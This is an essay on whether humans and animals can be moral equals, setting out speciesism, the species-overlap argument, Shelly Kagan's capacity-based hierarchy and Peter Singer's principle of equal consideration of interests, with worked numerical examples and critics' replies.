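# Whether humans and animals can be treated as moral equals without giving up animal protection or human priority

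## The ranking of humans above animals and what it is used to justify

Most people believe that animals matter morally and that humans matter more. The belief that humans have a higher moral status than other animals is called the human-animal hierarchy. For most of Western history, few thinkers seriously questioned it. Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, traces it to the great chain of being, which ranks everything that exists, from minerals and plants up through animals and humans to angels and God. This idea has roots in Aristotle's biology, and medieval Christian philosophers adopted it. Darwin rejected the fixed ranking but still wrote of "higher" and "lower" animals. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued over whether the hierarchy has any sound basis, and what would follow for animals and people if it had none.

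English law shows the ranking in practice. Under section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, it is an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering that one knew, or ought to have known, was likely. The same section exempts the destruction of an animal "in an appropriate and humane manner". A legal commentary, *Analysing the Arguments For* (2023), concludes that an owner may kill her animal for any reason, provided she does not make it suffer unnecessarily. Slaughterhouses come under *Council Regulation (EC) No 1099/2009*, which requires them to spare animals avoidable pain and distress during killing. They must keep the animals clean, stop them from slipping, and not leave them long without food or water. So a farmer may be prosecuted for beating a pig, but not for sending the same pig to a competent slaughterman.

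People use the ranking for three purposes. The first is to justify using animals at all. On this view, a pig ranks below a person, so people may eat it or test a drug on it, which they may not do to each other. The second is to limit that use. The pig ranks low but still counts for something, so its owner owes it freedom from needless suffering. Most animal welfare law rests on this idea, called the humane-use principle. The third is to settle conflicts. If a firefighter can rescue a tenant or the tenant's dog but not both, most people think the tenant comes first, and they explain this by saying that humans matter more.

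Someone can accept the ranking for one of these purposes and reject it for another. For example, they can hold that the tenant should be rescued first from the fire and that nobody may kill the dog for food. Anyone who gives up the ranking therefore has to ask separately whether each of the three purposes can still be justified.

### Standing, status, sentience, personhood

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, to any degree. A car has none, so scratching it wrongs only the owner. Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being with standing counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats the two terms as synonyms, but whether a being counts is a different question from how it counts, and the dispute over animals is mostly about the latter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* classes the ordinary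 ranking among "direct but unequal" theories, which hold that people owe something to the animal itself, but less than they owe one another. Indirect theories deny that animals have standing and forbid cruelty only for its effect on humans.

Philosophers put full moral status at the top of the scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its core is a very strong presumption against killing a being that has it, experimenting on it or making it suffer. This presumption is so strong that in normal circumstances nobody may kill one such being even to save several others. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help the being and a strong reason to treat it fairly.

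It is less clear what a lower status would mean. Dick Timmer, a philosopher at TU Dortmund University, distinguishes two ways status can vary, by how strong the reasons are to protect a being's interests and by which of its interests count at all. A rabbit's pain might count half as much as a human's, or it might count in full while the rabbit's interest in staying alive counts for nothing. When an owner wants her own animal killed, English law seems closer to the second pattern, because it limits the suffering she may cause but does not require her to keep the animal alive.

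Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them, is one of two capacities often cited as grounds for moral standing or status. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Peter Singer (1986) argues that a being without sentience has no interests to consider. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because nothing he does can affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented because it will suffer.

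Personhood means having capacities such as self-awareness, planning and moral reasoning. A newborn baby is human but has hardly any of these capacities, and a person need not be human. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* describes a lecture in which the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan gave the example of Superman, who belongs to another species and whom nobody considers less important for that. Kagan concluded that most people who rank humans above animals are really ranking persons above non-persons.

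### The word "speciesism"

Richard Ryder, then a clinical psychologist at an Oxford hospital, coined the word "speciesism" in the bath in 1970. According to Hopster, Ryder used it in a 400-word leaflet that he circulated in Oxford, and again in a 1971 essay. In the essay, he argued that "race" and "species" are both vague terms that classify creatures largely by physical appearance, and that prejudice on either ground is illogical in the same way. Singer, then a graduate student at Oxford, contacted Ryder within months and invited him to co-write a book. Ryder declined, and Singer published *Animal Liberation* alone in 1975. Dictionaries began to include "speciesism" in the 1980s.

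The meaning of "speciesism" has never been fully settled. In *Animal Liberation*, Singer defined it as a prejudice or bias in favour of the interests of one's own species. In *All Animals Are Equal*, a speciesist lets the interests of his own species "override the greater interests of members of other species". The second definition is narrower, since someone who favours humans only when the interests at stake are exactly equal is speciesist under the first but not the second. In *Speciesism and Painism*, Ryder (2023) describes discrimination against animals "merely because they are of another species", but he lists an apparent lack of rationality, which concerns capacities, among the irrelevant differences behind it. For him, only the ability to feel pain matters, in a broad sense that includes fear and boredom.

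Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, defines speciesism as any unjustified worse treatment or consideration of those outside a given species, whatever reason people offer for it. He considers restricting the word to worse treatment based on species membership alone, but decides against it because nobody restricts "racism" like that. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who says he looks down on other peoples for their less developed culture, and not for their race, is still a racist. On Horta's definition, speciesism is always wrong, so the dispute is over whether a particular preference for humans counts as speciesism. Horta accepts this, and keeps "anthropocentrism" as the neutral word for favouring humans.

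Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, objects that a definition of speciesism should not settle the question under debate. That seems right, at least where some parties openly defend favouring humans. A neutral definition is that speciesism gives a being's interests less weight because of its species, which leaves open whether this is always wrong. Under this definition, ranking beings by mental capacity is not speciesist, though it may be mistaken for other reasons.

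### Equal status is not equal treatment

In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft published her *Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, and Thomas Taylor, a London translator of Plato, replied with an anonymous satire, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. Taylor suggested that if her arguments worked for women, they would also work for dogs and horses, which he took to be absurd. Singer accepts the obvious reply that women can vote and dogs cannot, but thinks it shows only that a right to vote is meaningless for a dog. A right to an abortion is likewise meaningless for a man, and nobody infers that men count for more or less than women. The equality Singer wants to extend to animals is equal consideration of interests, which gives like interests the same weight, whoever has them.

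Giving interests equal weight often requires treating individuals differently. Horta imagines two patients in equal danger, one with liver disease and one with heart disease. A doctor who gave both the same drug would fail one of them. Horta uses this example against Mary Midgley, who defended the importance of species by pointing out that nobody can look after an animal without knowing what kind it is. Her point is true of choosing an animal's bedding and water supply, but it leaves open how much the animal's need for them matters.

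The inference also fails in the other direction, since a stronger reason to save one being than another does not prove that the first has higher status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Singer and Jeff McMahan, on quite different grounds, both think death is a far greater loss for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. If they are right, there is more reason to save the human than a rabbit even if the two have exactly the same status, because the human gains more from being rescued. (McMahan does rank the two differently, but for other reasons.) A parent also has a special reason to protect her own child, but no one thinks her child has higher status than the neighbour's. So the common conviction that the firefighter should save the tenant first is weaker evidence for the hierarchy than it looks. Equal status does, however, rule out discounting a pig's pain because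 it is a pig's.

### The species-overlap argument

Defenders of the hierarchy usually point to something humans have and animals lack, such as language, reason or moral responsibility. The standard reply is the species-overlap argument:

1. A capacity can justify ranking all humans above all animals only if all humans have it and no animals do.
2. For every capacity anyone has proposed, some humans lack it or some animals have it.
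3. So none of these capacities justifies ranking all humans above all animals.

The argument dates back to antiquity. Horta finds it in Porphyry, and later in Hume and Bentham. Bentham remarked that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old human infant. Many philosophers know it as "the argument from marginal cases". Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* traces that name to an opponent, Jan Narveson, and rejects the name because the humans in question are as human as anyone else.

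Premise 2 has an animal half and a human half, and only one of them needs to hold for each capacity. For the animal half, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* reviews supposedly human distinctions, including family ties, social problem-solving and the use of language, and finds none that is uncontroversially unique to humans. Meerkats, for example, stay with injured relatives at risk to themselves, and chickens recognise large numbers of individuals in their pecking order. A sceptic may well be right that no animal weighs moral principles. But the human half is very hard to deny, since newborns do not weigh moral principles and some people with severe brain damage never will.

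One reply is that a baby will develop the capacity in time. Singer answers that a fetus has the same potential, so anyone who relies on this argument must also oppose abortion, which some people willingly do. His stronger answer is that the argument doesn't cover humans with irreversible brain damage. He asks researchers whether they would perform their experiment on an orphaned infant if that were the only way to save many lives. If not, he says, their readiness to use an ape or a mouse, which is more aware of what is happening to it, is simple discrimination.

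Appeals to special relationships have the same problem. Some say that humans may put each other first because they share bonds of sympathy or solidarity. Animal Ethics points to orphans and elderly people with whom nobody has such a bond, and Horta adds that many people are closer to some animal than to most humans. These examples count against the claim that actual affection sets all humans apart, but they are weaker against the view that belonging to the same group gives reasons for loyalty whether or not anyone feels it.

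The argument leaves two options, but it does not prove that humans and animals are equal. One option is to keep the capacity as the test and accept that humans who lack it also rank lower, which most people find repugnant but which involves no contradiction. The other is to drop the capacity as a test, in which case it no longer counts against animals. The argument does not refute a ranking of individuals, on which most humans stand above most animals and a few do not. It also does not refute defences that name no checkable trait, such as the claim that being human is enough in itself, or that only humans have souls. Horta rejects those defences as question-begging, but that is a separate argument and needs its own support.

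The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* lists several ways to resist the choice. One is to find an attribute that more humans share. Another is to grant the remaining humans full status on secondary grounds ("by courtesy" or "by proxy"). A third is to give up the assumption that status depends on individual attributes at all.

### The argument for abandoning the hierarchy

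The case against the hierarchy can now go into premises:

1. People justify exploiting animals by ranking humans above them.
2. The ranking has no sound basis.
3. Without the ranking, that justification fails.
4. So the usual justification for exploiting animals fails.

Kant's view is a clear example of premise 1, because he infers permission to use animals from the higher rank of humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that the capacity to think "I" raises a human being infinitely above every other being on earth, and that animals are things "with which one may deal and dispose at one's discretion". He did condemn cruelty to animals, on the ground that it hardens people towards each other. Premise 1 can also be read as the psychological claim that belief in human superiority leads people to exploit animals. That claim needs a different kind of evidence, because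 people might eat meat from habit and cite the ranking only when someone asks them to defend it.

Premise 2 draws on the species-overlap argument and has the same limits. It gets some further support from a survey of theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which found none that fully explains why infants and severely impaired people have full moral status while most animals do not. The survey does not prove that no theory could. The conclusion is modest, since it removes one justification but leaves others possible, such as that some uses of animals do them no wrong even if animals are our moral equals.

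One worry about rejecting the ranking is that doing so would undermine the case for humane treatment along with the case for exploitation. If people owe animals care because humans hold a higher position that carries duties, then denying that position may remove the duties. First Things' *More Evidence that Animal Liberationists Seek Human/Animal Equality* argues that being exceptional gives humans special rights but also special obligations, including obligations to care for one another and for the environment, so destroying the belief is "a very dangerous course". Existing legal protections regulate the use of animals, so they too might have little left to regulate if that use were no longer permitted.

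The other worry is that if humans do not rank above animals, the firefighter may have no reason to choose the tenant, and medical researchers may have no reason to put patients before mice. Worse, equality among humans may become harder to defend. Many accounts of human rights rest on a dignity that all humans share and no animal has, which is a kind of rank. Without that rank, it may be hard to explain why a brilliant human and a severely impaired one have equal rights.

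Philosophers have given four main answers to these worries. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, argues that animals have moral standing but a lower status than people, and that greater mental capacities bring higher status. Singer holds that like interests count equally whoever has them, so humans come first only when they have more at stake. Others hold that no animal, human or not, ranks above any other. Still others, including Bernard Williams, hold that humans may favour fellow humans because they are human, without having to show that humanity is worth more from a neutral point of view.

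## The view that greater mental capacities give higher status

Shelly Kagan defended ranking people above animals in his 2016 Uehiro Lectures at Oxford and then in his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). His position, which he calls the hierarchical view, also ranks some animals below others. The main rival view, which he calls unitarianism, holds that all beings with moral standing have the same status. On both views, a person can take priority over a mouse when the person has more to lose. If they stand to lose exactly the same amount, unitarians consider the two losses equally bad, while Kagan considers the person's loss worse.

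Kagan ranks individuals by their mental capacities, not by species. He imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin and starts writing poetry and discussing its plans for next summer. It is still a dog, but he would give it the same status as an ordinary human adult. The species-overlap argument therefore does not refute him, but a consequence of his view is that some humans may rank below others. Much of the dispute over his view is about whether he can limit this consequence.

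### Why more capacity might mean more status

Kagan starts from a short abstract argument:

1. The features that give a being moral standing come in degrees.
2. Unless something special prevents it, a being with more of these features counts for more.
3. People have more of them than animals do, and some animals have more than others.
4. So people have a higher status than animals, and some animals have a higher status than others.

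*Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang 2024) explains that, on Kagan's account, either sentience or agency is enough for moral standing. Agency means that a being has preferences about how its life should go, and so has a will that merits respect.

The second premise is more doubtful. Jason Schukraft of the research group Rethink Priorities points out in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* that age also comes in degrees. In many countries people must be 18 to vote, but a 60-year-old's vote does not count for more than a 20-year-old's. Sentience might work the same way, as a threshold that a being either meets or doesn't. Kagan's premise allows for such cases, because it only describes what to expect when there is no special explanation. Equal votes have a special explanation, since they stop some citizens from having more political power than others.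 A unitarian would need a similar explanation for equal status. One candidate is that status depends on whether there is anyone for whom things can go well or badly, which is a yes-or-no question. It is hard to say who has the burden of proof, so the abstract argument doesn't settle much without support from particular cases.

Agency causes a separate problem. Kagan understands a desire as a disposition to act in ways that tend, given one's beliefs, to bring something about. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, object that this definition also fits thermostats and moss, which grows away from the sun, though Kagan thinks neither has standing. Kagan replied that real beliefs and desires need more complex representations than a thermostat or a plant has, but Brouwer and van der Deijl doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between levels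 of complexity. If they are right that only sentience gives standing, Kagan would have to explain why planning or self-government should raise a being's status.

### The argument from distribution

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism concerns how well-being is spread. Suppose that all men were extremely well off and all women extremely badly off. Most people would find this troubling whatever the total amount of well-being. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, sets out four principles that Kagan considers as explanations:

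- Egalitarianism: it is bad in itself when some are much worse off than others.
- Prioritarianism: a benefit does more good the worse off its recipient is.
- Sufficientarianism: everyone should reach a decent minimum, and those below it come first.
- Desert: well-being should match what each individual deserves.

Even a mouse that lives well has far less well-being than most people, because it has no science, art or deep friendships. If mice have the same status as people, then on any of the four principles their situation is a serious moral problem. People would have to shift resources to mice, snakes, birds and frogs. Kagan suggests that they might have to leave out expensive cheese for the mice. He finds this absurd and wants to keep at least one of the four principles, so he gives up equal status.

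An example from Schukraft illustrates the problem. Suppose the best possible mouse life scores 10 and the best possible human life scores 100. One mouse is at 9, close to the best life it could have, and one human is at 10, which is miserable for a human. A benefactor can raise either of them by one point. A prioritarian who accepts equal status has to help the mouse, because 9 is lower than 10. So does an egalitarian, because helping the mouse closes the gap between them, while helping the human doubles it. A sufficientarian who sets the decent minimum at 50 would find the mouse 41 points short and the human 40. No mouse could reach that minimum, so even the happiest mouse would always have a claim to help.

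Kagan's solution is to make the principles sensitive to status. For sufficientarianism, as Crummett explains, this means a lower minimum for mice. If theirs is 5, the mouse at 9 is comfortably above it, the human is still 40 points short, and the benefactor should help the human. The other principles have no minimum, but one can still measure each being's level against its status. A simple way is to divide the level by the status. If a human has a status of 1 and a mouse has a status of 0.1, the results are as follows:

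| Case | Levels (human, mouse) | Worse off | Levels divided by status | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human, typical mouse | 70, 7 | Mouse | 70, 70 | Neither |
| Miserable human, contented mouse | 10, 9 | Mouse | 10, 90 | Human |
| Comfortable human, struggling mouse | 60, 4 | Mouse | 60, 40 | Mouse |

In the top row, the adjustment removes the inequality that Kagan refuses to regard as unjust. The bottom row shows that the adjustment does not always favour humans. Schukraft uses the same figures, 60 and 4, to show that Kagan's view may still give a mouse priority, depending on how far apart the two statuses are. With a mouse status of 0.05, for example, the mouse's adjusted level would be 80, so the human would count as worse off.

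Status also affects how much a benefit is worth. Schukraft multiplies an amount of welfare by the status of the being that has it, and calls the result status-adjusted welfare. One point for a mouse with a status of 0.1 is worth a tenth of a point for a human. This multiplication is separate from the division in the table. Multiplying the mouse's level of 9 by its status would give 0.9, which would make it look even worse off. In the bottom row, the mouse is worse off for a being of its status, but each point it gains is worth less. Whether it should come first therefore depends on how much extra weight the worse off get.

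### Cheese, elves and Greenland sharks

Brouwer and van der Deijl deny that unitarians would have to spend heavily on mice. They imagine someone with $10, who can buy a malaria net for a person or a fine cheese for a mouse. A prioritarian considers the size of a benefit as well as who receives it. If the net is worth 5 points to the person and the cheese is worth 0.1 to the mouse, the mouse's benefit would need more than fifty times the weight to outweigh the person's. People may also be able to fare worse than mice, because they remember past suffering and dread what is coming, so the worst off of all may well be human. People also know little about how to make mice happier. The cheese might disturb their habitat, and protecting them from predators may harm the predators. Brouwer and van der Deijl admit that their reply may not work for sufficientarianism.

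They also find it odd that Kagan objects that a moral view demands too much, because in *The Limits of Morality* he defended consequentialism against the same objection. He argued there that people should change their lives rather than deny that they fall short.

Kagan has a good answer to both points, because his main objection was never about how much people would have to sacrifice. Crummett notes that in some passages Kagan objects to the mere idea that it is unjust for mice to be worse off than people, whether or not anyone can do much about it. Suppose a benefactor could give the same benefit to either a mouse or a fairly well-off person, without sacrificing anything herself. A unitarian who accepts one of the four principles seems to have a strong reason to choose the mouse. Crummett agrees that this is hard to believe, but argues that it is no evidence for a hierarchy.

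Crummett's main example is the elves of fantasy fiction, who have roughly human minds but live for many centuries. On Kagan's view, elves and humans would have about the same status, but humans would be much worse off because they die so young. Yet readers of these stories do not think that society should heavily favour humans to make up for it. An elf philosopher could use Kagan's reasoning to conclude that humans must have a lower status than elves, which seems wrong. A real example is the Greenland shark, which lives for an estimated three to five hundred years, while a mouse lives for one or two. Crummett supposes for the sake of argument that their mental capacities are about equal, which would give them about the same status on Kagan's view. If a zookeeper could improve either the sharks' tank or the mice's cage, the mice's shorter lives would still not be a strong reason to choose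 the mice, and a difference in status could not explain why.

Crummett thinks people care less about inequalities caused by nature than about those caused by other people. If this attitude is justified, a unitarian can use it to explain why the gap between humans and mice is not unjust. If it is a mistake, people's reactions to natural inequalities are unreliable, including the reaction to mice on which Kagan relies. Kagan might say that mice and sharks both have good enough lives for beings of their status, so neither has a claim. Crummett answers that people's idea of a good enough life depends on how long a species usually lives. Elves would think an elf who died at eighty had lost most of its life, but few people think this of a human who dies at eighty. Kagan's account, however, should set the same minimum for a good enough life for both.

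Crummett's explanation is open to question, because many people think that a child born blind has a claim to extra help even though nobody caused the blindness. Natural causes therefore can't be the full explanation, and perhaps people compare each individual with others of its own kind. But Kagan rejects the idea that claims of fairness arise only within a species, because he sees no clear reason for it. The elves and sharks therefore remain a problem for Kagan even if Crummett's explanation of them is wrong.

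### Whether the intuitions are biased

Kagan's argument also relies on the feeling that large transfers to mice would be absurd. Ouyang suspects that this feeling comes from power. An emperor of ancient China would have found it absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people, as would a slave owner or a pharaoh. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Ouyang argues that powerful people tend to confuse what suits them with what is right, and that this tendency is likely to be stronger towards animals. Humans have more power over animals than any emperor had over his subjects, and find it harder to tell what animals feel and need. Human subjects can also correct a ruler's bias by petitioning, boycotting or rebelling, which animals cannot do.

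The philosopher Jeff Sebo makes a similar criticism, which Elmore (2022) summarises and tries to answer in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*. Sebo thinks that people underestimate both the mental capacities and the moral status of animals, partly because taking animals seriously would force them to change how they live. He would therefore rely more on general principles and less on reactions to simple cases. Elmore replies that the existence of a widespread bias does not prove that Kagan shares it, especially since Kagan condemns the way people treat animals. He adds that animal ethicists belong to a subculture with its own entrenched ideas, mostly opposed to hierarchy. That is fair, but if both sides have reason to distrust their reactions, Sebo's advice to rely on principles seems stronger.

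A stronger reply is that most people see no need to compensate mice for having shorter lives than Greenland sharks, even though no human privilege is at stake. So bias in favour of humans can't fully explain why transfers to mice seem absurd. This helps Kagan only a little, because the same case suggests that the apparent absurdity has nothing to do with status. Ouyang claims only that the intuition against large-scale transfers of resources to animals is too weak to refute unitarianism, not that he has shown people should make such transfers.

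### The charge of counting capacities twice

Kagan also argues more directly, from a case in which a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches and only one can be cured. He thinks it more important to cure the human. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees, but for a different reason: toothache stops people from working, learning and enjoying their friends' company, so the human has more welfare at stake. To remove this difference, Lloyd describes a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The human was doing nothing in particular, and both pains are equally bad, pass quickly and leave no memory. Lloyd thinks the two pains matter equally. Kagan agreed when Lloyd first put the case to him. He later said he was inclined to think the human's pain counts for more, though he felt this less strongly than in the toothache case.

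Kagan could say that status matters little for tiny harms and much more for serious ones, and Lloyd accepts that this would be consistent. But testing it would require a serious harm that is exactly as bad for an animal as for a human. Such cases are hard to construct because serious harms nearly always disrupt more of a human's life than of an animal's.

A closely related objection is that Kagan counts the same capacities twice. Suppose that a person who dies now loses 50 points of future well-being and a dog loses 5. A unitarian already has ten times as much reason to save the person. If the dog has a status of 0.5, Kagan multiplies its loss by 0.5 and gets 2.5, so the person's loss counts twenty times as much. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that Kagan uses the person's richer mind first to explain why she has more to lose, and then again to make each point of her loss count for more.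 They find it even stranger to appeal to capacities when these don't affect the size of the loss. If a villain forces someone to inflict a fixed amount of pain on either a human or an animal, and the victim will forget it immediately, Brouwer and van der Deijl see no reason why the human's ability to appreciate fine art should matter.

Schukraft takes the worry seriously and suggests a way to reduce it. Kagan can say that status rests on capacities such as self-awareness and self-government, which also happen to affect how much welfare a being can have, rather than on the capacity for welfare itself. Those capacities would still be counted twice, but that is not always a mistake. For example, a severe illness can make a treatment more beneficial and also give the patient priority for being worse off. But Kagan needs an independent reason to count the capacities a second time, and such a reason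 is hard to find when a pain doesn't affect either victim's plans.

It is easier to find a reason for rights to vary with mental capacity. Many philosophers hold that rights protect a person's ability to run her own life, so a being with less of that ability might have weaker rights. Under Lloyd's formula for this idea, it is wrong to cause a victim *h* units of pain unless doing so produces at least *m* × *h* units of benefit, where *m* rises with the victim's status. If *m* were 10 for a fish and 1,000 for a person, justifying two units of pain would take 20 units of benefit if the victim were a fish and 2,000 if the victim were a person.

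This also fits one of Kagan's most persuasive cases, in which a man stranded on a desert island can survive only by killing fish. Elmore explains that if a fish had the same right to life as a person, the man would have to starve rather than kill it, just as he would if the only way to survive were to kill another castaway. Most people think he may eat the fish. The double-counting objection has less force here, because autonomy explains why the right exists and doesn't simply add to the size of the loss. But many humans also have little autonomy, which is the hardest problem for Kagan's ranking.

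### Superior beings and people with severe impairments

Kagan concedes that his view has three implications that may trouble people. The one that troubles him least is that some beings, such as aliens or in principle AIs, could have a higher status than humans. He finds this humbling but acceptable. It would not follow that such beings may enslave humans, just as his view does not imply that humans may do as they like with dogs.

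Kagan finds it harder to accept what the view implies for humans with cognitive impairments so severe that they lack the capacities of a person. If status depended only on current capacities, these humans would rank with animals of similar abilities. Kagan responds with what he calls modal personhood, the fact that someone could have been a person. A man who suffered brain damage in a car accident would be a person today without the accident, and Kagan thinks this raises his status. The capacities that babies will develop later raise their status in a similar way. But modal personhood only adds to the status of a being that already has standing. It puts the injured man above an animal with the same abilities, but may still leave him below an ordinary adult.

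Modal personhood comes in degrees, which depend on how different the world would have to be for the individual to be a person. A dog's modal personhood is very weak, because it could have been a person only if, say, someone had invented a therapy that gave dogs human intelligence. The case of humans with genetic impairments is less clear, because some philosophers think that nobody could have been born with a different genome. If they are right, someone impaired from conception could never have been a person. Kagan is inclined to reject their view about genomes.

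Lloyd asks why someone's status should depend on what they could have been. The best justification he can find is that no one should lose status through bad luck. He then compares two children born poor, one whose parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth and one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich but has no stronger claim to help. If coming close to wealth doesn't strengthen a child's claim to help, it is unclear why what someone could have been should affect their status. Lloyd also notes that Kagan doesn't let bad luck lower status but does let good luck raise it, since a dog born with a human mind through a genetic fluke would get full status.

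Lloyd constructs the appeal to luck on Kagan's behalf, and Kagan is not committed to it. He could say that modal personhood simply matters, and cite people's strong feeling that a brain-damaged human has suffered a tragedy and a healthy dog has not. But that feeling might only show that the human has lost something, which a unitarian can also say. Kagan's better reply is that the alternatives have problems too. If typical humans have more welfare at stake than severely impaired humans, a unitarian may also have to treat the typical human's toothache first. Lloyd accepts this for consequentialists but thinks, as many people will, that it is far less objectionable than giving less weight to an impaired person's equally strong interests.

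### Normal variation and the limited hierarchy

The third implication is that ordinary adults who have better memories or plan further ahead than others would seem to have a slightly higher status. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He is fairly comfortable replying that such differences are trivial compared with the gap between a person and a fly, and that people can ignore them in practice. But he knows that many readers will not accept even a tiny difference in status between adults.

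For them he offers practical realism, the view that philosophers should judge moral rules by how well they suit real people, who have limited knowledge and limited motivation. Nobody could reliably sort beings into a hundred levels of status, and the more levels there are, the more mistakes people would make. The best rules would therefore use only a few levels, probably no more than about six. Status would rise in steps, like a staircase, and all ordinary adults would stand on the same one. Kagan calls this a limited hierarchy and sketches how it might look:

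- persons
- the animals closest to persons, such as great apes, dolphins, whales and squid
- highly intelligent animals, such as dogs, pigs and parrots
- mid-level animals, such as rabbits, cows and squirrels
- lower animals, such as fish, reptiles and most birds
- insects and spiders

Kagan stresses that this is only an illustration, because he knows too little about what particular animals can do. People would normally decide an animal's status by its species, since they can't test every animal they meet, but would make exceptions in clear cases like the poetry-writing retriever. Humans with severe impairments could be another exception, but he leaves open where they would stand. People may be bad at telling who falls just short of being a person, and may be unable to bring themselves to treat impaired humans like animals, so the best rules might give all but the most extreme cases the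 same status as everyone else.

Ouyang argues that practical realism makes status depend on who is judging. In his example, a doctor can save only one of two ordinary men, Peter and Luka. Human rules give both men a status of 1, but an alien who can easily tell 100,000 levels of status apart has rules that give Peter 1.1 and Luka 1. Before adjusting for status, Peter's future life is worth 1 and Luka's is worth 1.05. Once these values are weighted by status, the doctor should save Luka under human rules (1.05 to 1) but Peter under the alien's (1.1 to 1.05). Practical realism implies that both sets of rules are literally true, which Ouyang finds implausible. He adds that humans may one day become as discerning as the alien, and then the problem of normal variation would return.

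A reviewer of Ouyang's paper replied that a rule consequentialist, who thinks that the right rules are those with the best results, can accept this relativism, since different communities may need different rules. One could add that no doctor ever gets contradictory instructions, because a human doctor should follow the human rules and an alien doctor the alien ones, much as a surgeon and a passer-by can have different duties to the same injured man. But Peter and Luka would then be equals only because humans are poor at telling them apart, and most people who believe in human equality think that it rests on something about Peter and Luka themselves.

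Practical realism could also undermine the hierarchy it is meant to simplify. If people are bad enough at judging minds, the best rules might contain only one level of status, which would be unitarianism. Kagan admits this is possible but thinks it is too pessimistic, since people can surely tell a person from a fish. He also says that the number of levels is partly an empirical question, and that he has not shown how any basic moral theory would produce a hierarchy.

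### What the view implies for farms and laboratories

Kagan worries that readers will take his ranking as an excuse for how people now treat animals. He calls that treatment "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and says animals count for far more than people ordinarily admit. According to Brouwer and van der Deijl, he also thinks that his view, once worked out in detail, will probably require people to become vegetarians and stop hunting for pleasure. So he keeps human priority but denies that it justifies most of the ways people now use animals.

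Kagan himself says, however, that his book does not contain the argument for that conclusion, which depends on how steep the hierarchy is. Suppose that a pig loses 30 points of well-being from living in a crowded shed and dying early, and that the people who eat it gain 3 points more pleasure than another meal would give them. If nothing else matters, farming the pig is wrong whenever its status is above 0.1. At 0.5, the pig's loss counts as 15, five times the eaters' gain. At 0.01, it counts as 0.3, which is less than their gain. Kagan clearly believes that a pig's status is not that low, but the idea of a hierarchy does not rule it out. Stronger rights for animals would change the calculation, but he would then have to say how strong those rights are.

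Kagan also suspects that many efforts to win decent treatment for animals will fail until more philosophers accept a hierarchy. Elmore agrees that accepting one could be a practical advantage, since people may be more willing to help animals if they don't first have to believe that a mouse is their equal. Neither offers evidence for this prediction about how people respond to moral arguments.

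## The view that like interests count equally

Peter Singer's view is the best-known form of unitarianism. It rests on his principle of equal consideration of interests, so he counts a mouse's loss as much as an equal loss to a person.

### What the principle requires

In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), a rewritten edition of his 1975 book, Singer starts from equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, strength and moral capacity, and even in how much pleasure and pain they can feel. If equality depended on people being alike, he argues, "we would have to stop demanding equality". He therefore takes human equality to be a rule about how to treat people, whatever their abilities, so a lack of ability can't exclude animals from it. Singer objects to limiting the rule to humans on the grounds that racists and sexists also restrict equality to their own group.

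Under the principle, people should teach a child to read, while a pig may need only other pigs, enough food and room to roam. But suppose a farmer and her pig are both injured, the pig is in worse pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If nothing else is at stake, the pig should get it. The principle also rules out favouring some animals over others with similar interests, as people do when they protect dogs but not pigs.

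The view applies to every being that can suffer or enjoy life, so Singer reviews the evidence about which animals can. Researchers at the University of Bristol offered chickens two foods of different colours, one of which contained an anti-inflammatory drug. Lame birds ate more of the drugged food than healthy birds did, and the more they ate, the less they limped. The biologist Victoria Braithwaite found that fish injected in the lips with vinegar or bee venom breathed faster, rubbed their lips and ignored things they would normally react to, and that they returned to normal sooner when given morphine. Singer accepts that fish can suffer, but notes that scientists have studied only a few of about 33,000 species.

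Against Singer's principle, Kagan suggests that it might matter whose pain it is, so that a human's pain counts for more than an animal's equal pain. If this is only an intuition, he says, so is Singer's belief that sentience is the right place to draw the line. Hopster replies that Singer's principle fits widely shared values of fairness and non-discrimination, and that a racist could argue as Kagan does by saying it matters whether the pain is a white man's. He adds that people who believe human pain counts for more also benefit from that belief, which is a reason to distrust it. These are good reasons to prefer Singer's principle, but they won't persuade someone who already thinks that species differs from race in a way that matters.

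### Singer's account of killing

Many people who condemn cruelty to animals see little wrong with killing them painlessly. According to Delon's *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, the usual reason is that death matters less for animals than for persons, who are self-conscious and make long-term plans. Singer partly agrees. In a passage that Hopster quotes, he says that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, but that death is "a greater or lesser loss" depending on how far the being was aware of its existence over time and how good its future would have been. Singer can therefore favour saving the tenant before her dog, because she probably has more years ahead and plans that her death would ruin. Apart from her own loss, her family and friends may also suffer more.

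Singer (2011) develops this account in *Taking Life*, a chapter of his book *Practical Ethics*. At the time he was a preference utilitarian, meaning he thought people should satisfy the preferences of everyone affected as far as possible. Killing a woman who wants to finish her studies and have children frustrates her strongest preferences. Some animals, however, may be conscious without any sense of themselves as existing over time. Such an animal falls asleep without expecting anything and wakes without knowing that it existed before. Singer thinks that painlessly killing it in its sleep and creating a similar animal would be no different, from the animals' point of view, from one animal falling asleep and waking up.

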